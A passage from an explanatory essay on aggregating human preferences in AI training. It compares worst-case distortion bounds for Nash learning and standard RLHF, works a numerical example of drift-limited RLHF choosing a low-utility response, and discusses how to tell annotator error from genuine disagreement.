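which is about 5 when β is 10. No method can guarantee a lower distortion when each person makes one comparison. The table gives approximate results for large β.

| | Nash learning | Standard RLHF |
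|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift | β/2 | Between β and β²/4 |
| Limit on drift | β/2 | Can grow exponentially with β |

The bound for Nash learning has a short proof. Let *U* be average utility and let *c* = ½(1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β)). Gölz and colleagues show that for any two policies,

P(π ≻ π′) − ½ ≤ (β/4)*U*(π) − *cU*(π′).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best policy's average utility is at most β/(4*c*) = *D*(β) times the Nash policy's. For standard RLHF without a limit on drift, the proof has to use this kind of inequality twice, which gives a factor of *D*(β)² instead.

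Limiting how far a model can drift from the original can make standard RLHF much worse. Suppose β is still 10, and one person in 5,000 has a utility of 1 for *b* and 0 for *a* and *c*. Everyone else has a utility of 1 for *c*, 0.1 for *a* and 0 for *b*. Almost all the comparisons involve *c*, which nearly always wins. But because of the tiny minority, *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, about 2.5 times in 10,000 instead of 2.2, so *b* gets a higher reward than *a*. If the original model almost never produces *c* and the limit keeps it from starting to, training makes it choose *b* over *a*. The average utility of *b* is 0.0002, which is 500 times lower than the 0.1 for *a*.

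This failure depends on annotators mostly comparing responses that the model rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether standard RLHF can do as badly if the comparisons match the model's own output. Their bounds are for the worst case, so they don't measure how much welfare a typical model loses. But they give a reason to prefer Nash learning when developers know little about the population, because its guarantee holds whichever pairs annotators compare. The bounds also assume that one person's utility of 1 is comparable to another's.

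### When disagreement is error

Annotators can disagree about facts as well as about what they want. If they disagree about whether a proof is valid, some of them are wrong, and the developers should estimate the truth instead of giving each opinion its fair share of influence. Defenders of standard RLHF can say that the Bradley–Terry model is meant for this, since it treats annotators' judgments as noisy measurements of the same quantity. Halpern and colleagues note that the model has worked well on tasks where people largely agree.

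This defence succeeds if there is one underlying reward and annotators' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model. With enough data, freely adjustable scores then approach the true reward, apart from a constant added to every score, whichever pairs the annotators compare. Adding a copy makes no difference because it has the same true score as the original, and majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Copies and cycles cause problems only when no single set of scores can describe the annotators' choices.

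When annotators do want different things, better estimation may not help. Procaccia and colleagues describe two populations of two annotators each. In the first, both annotators prefer *b* to *a* two-thirds of the time. In the second, one annotator almost always prefers *b*, while the other prefers *a* about two-thirds of the time. In both populations, *b* wins two-thirds of the pooled comparisons. But the annotators' own rewards for *b* exceed those for *a* by an average of 0.69 in the first population, and by an average that can be arbitrarily large in the second. No method can recover this average from the pooled comparisons, however many there are.

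More data from each annotator can help separate error from disagreement. One comparison per person is not enough to tell a population of indifferent people from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different kinds of annotator and how common they are. Asking the same person the same question twice also helps, because someone who changes their answer is probably careless or close to indifferent.

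Consistent answers can still be wrong. If most annotators prefer a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the standard fit and a majority vote will both reward the false answer. For questions with a right answer, developers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from annotators' preferences, such as the result of running the code or checking the proof.
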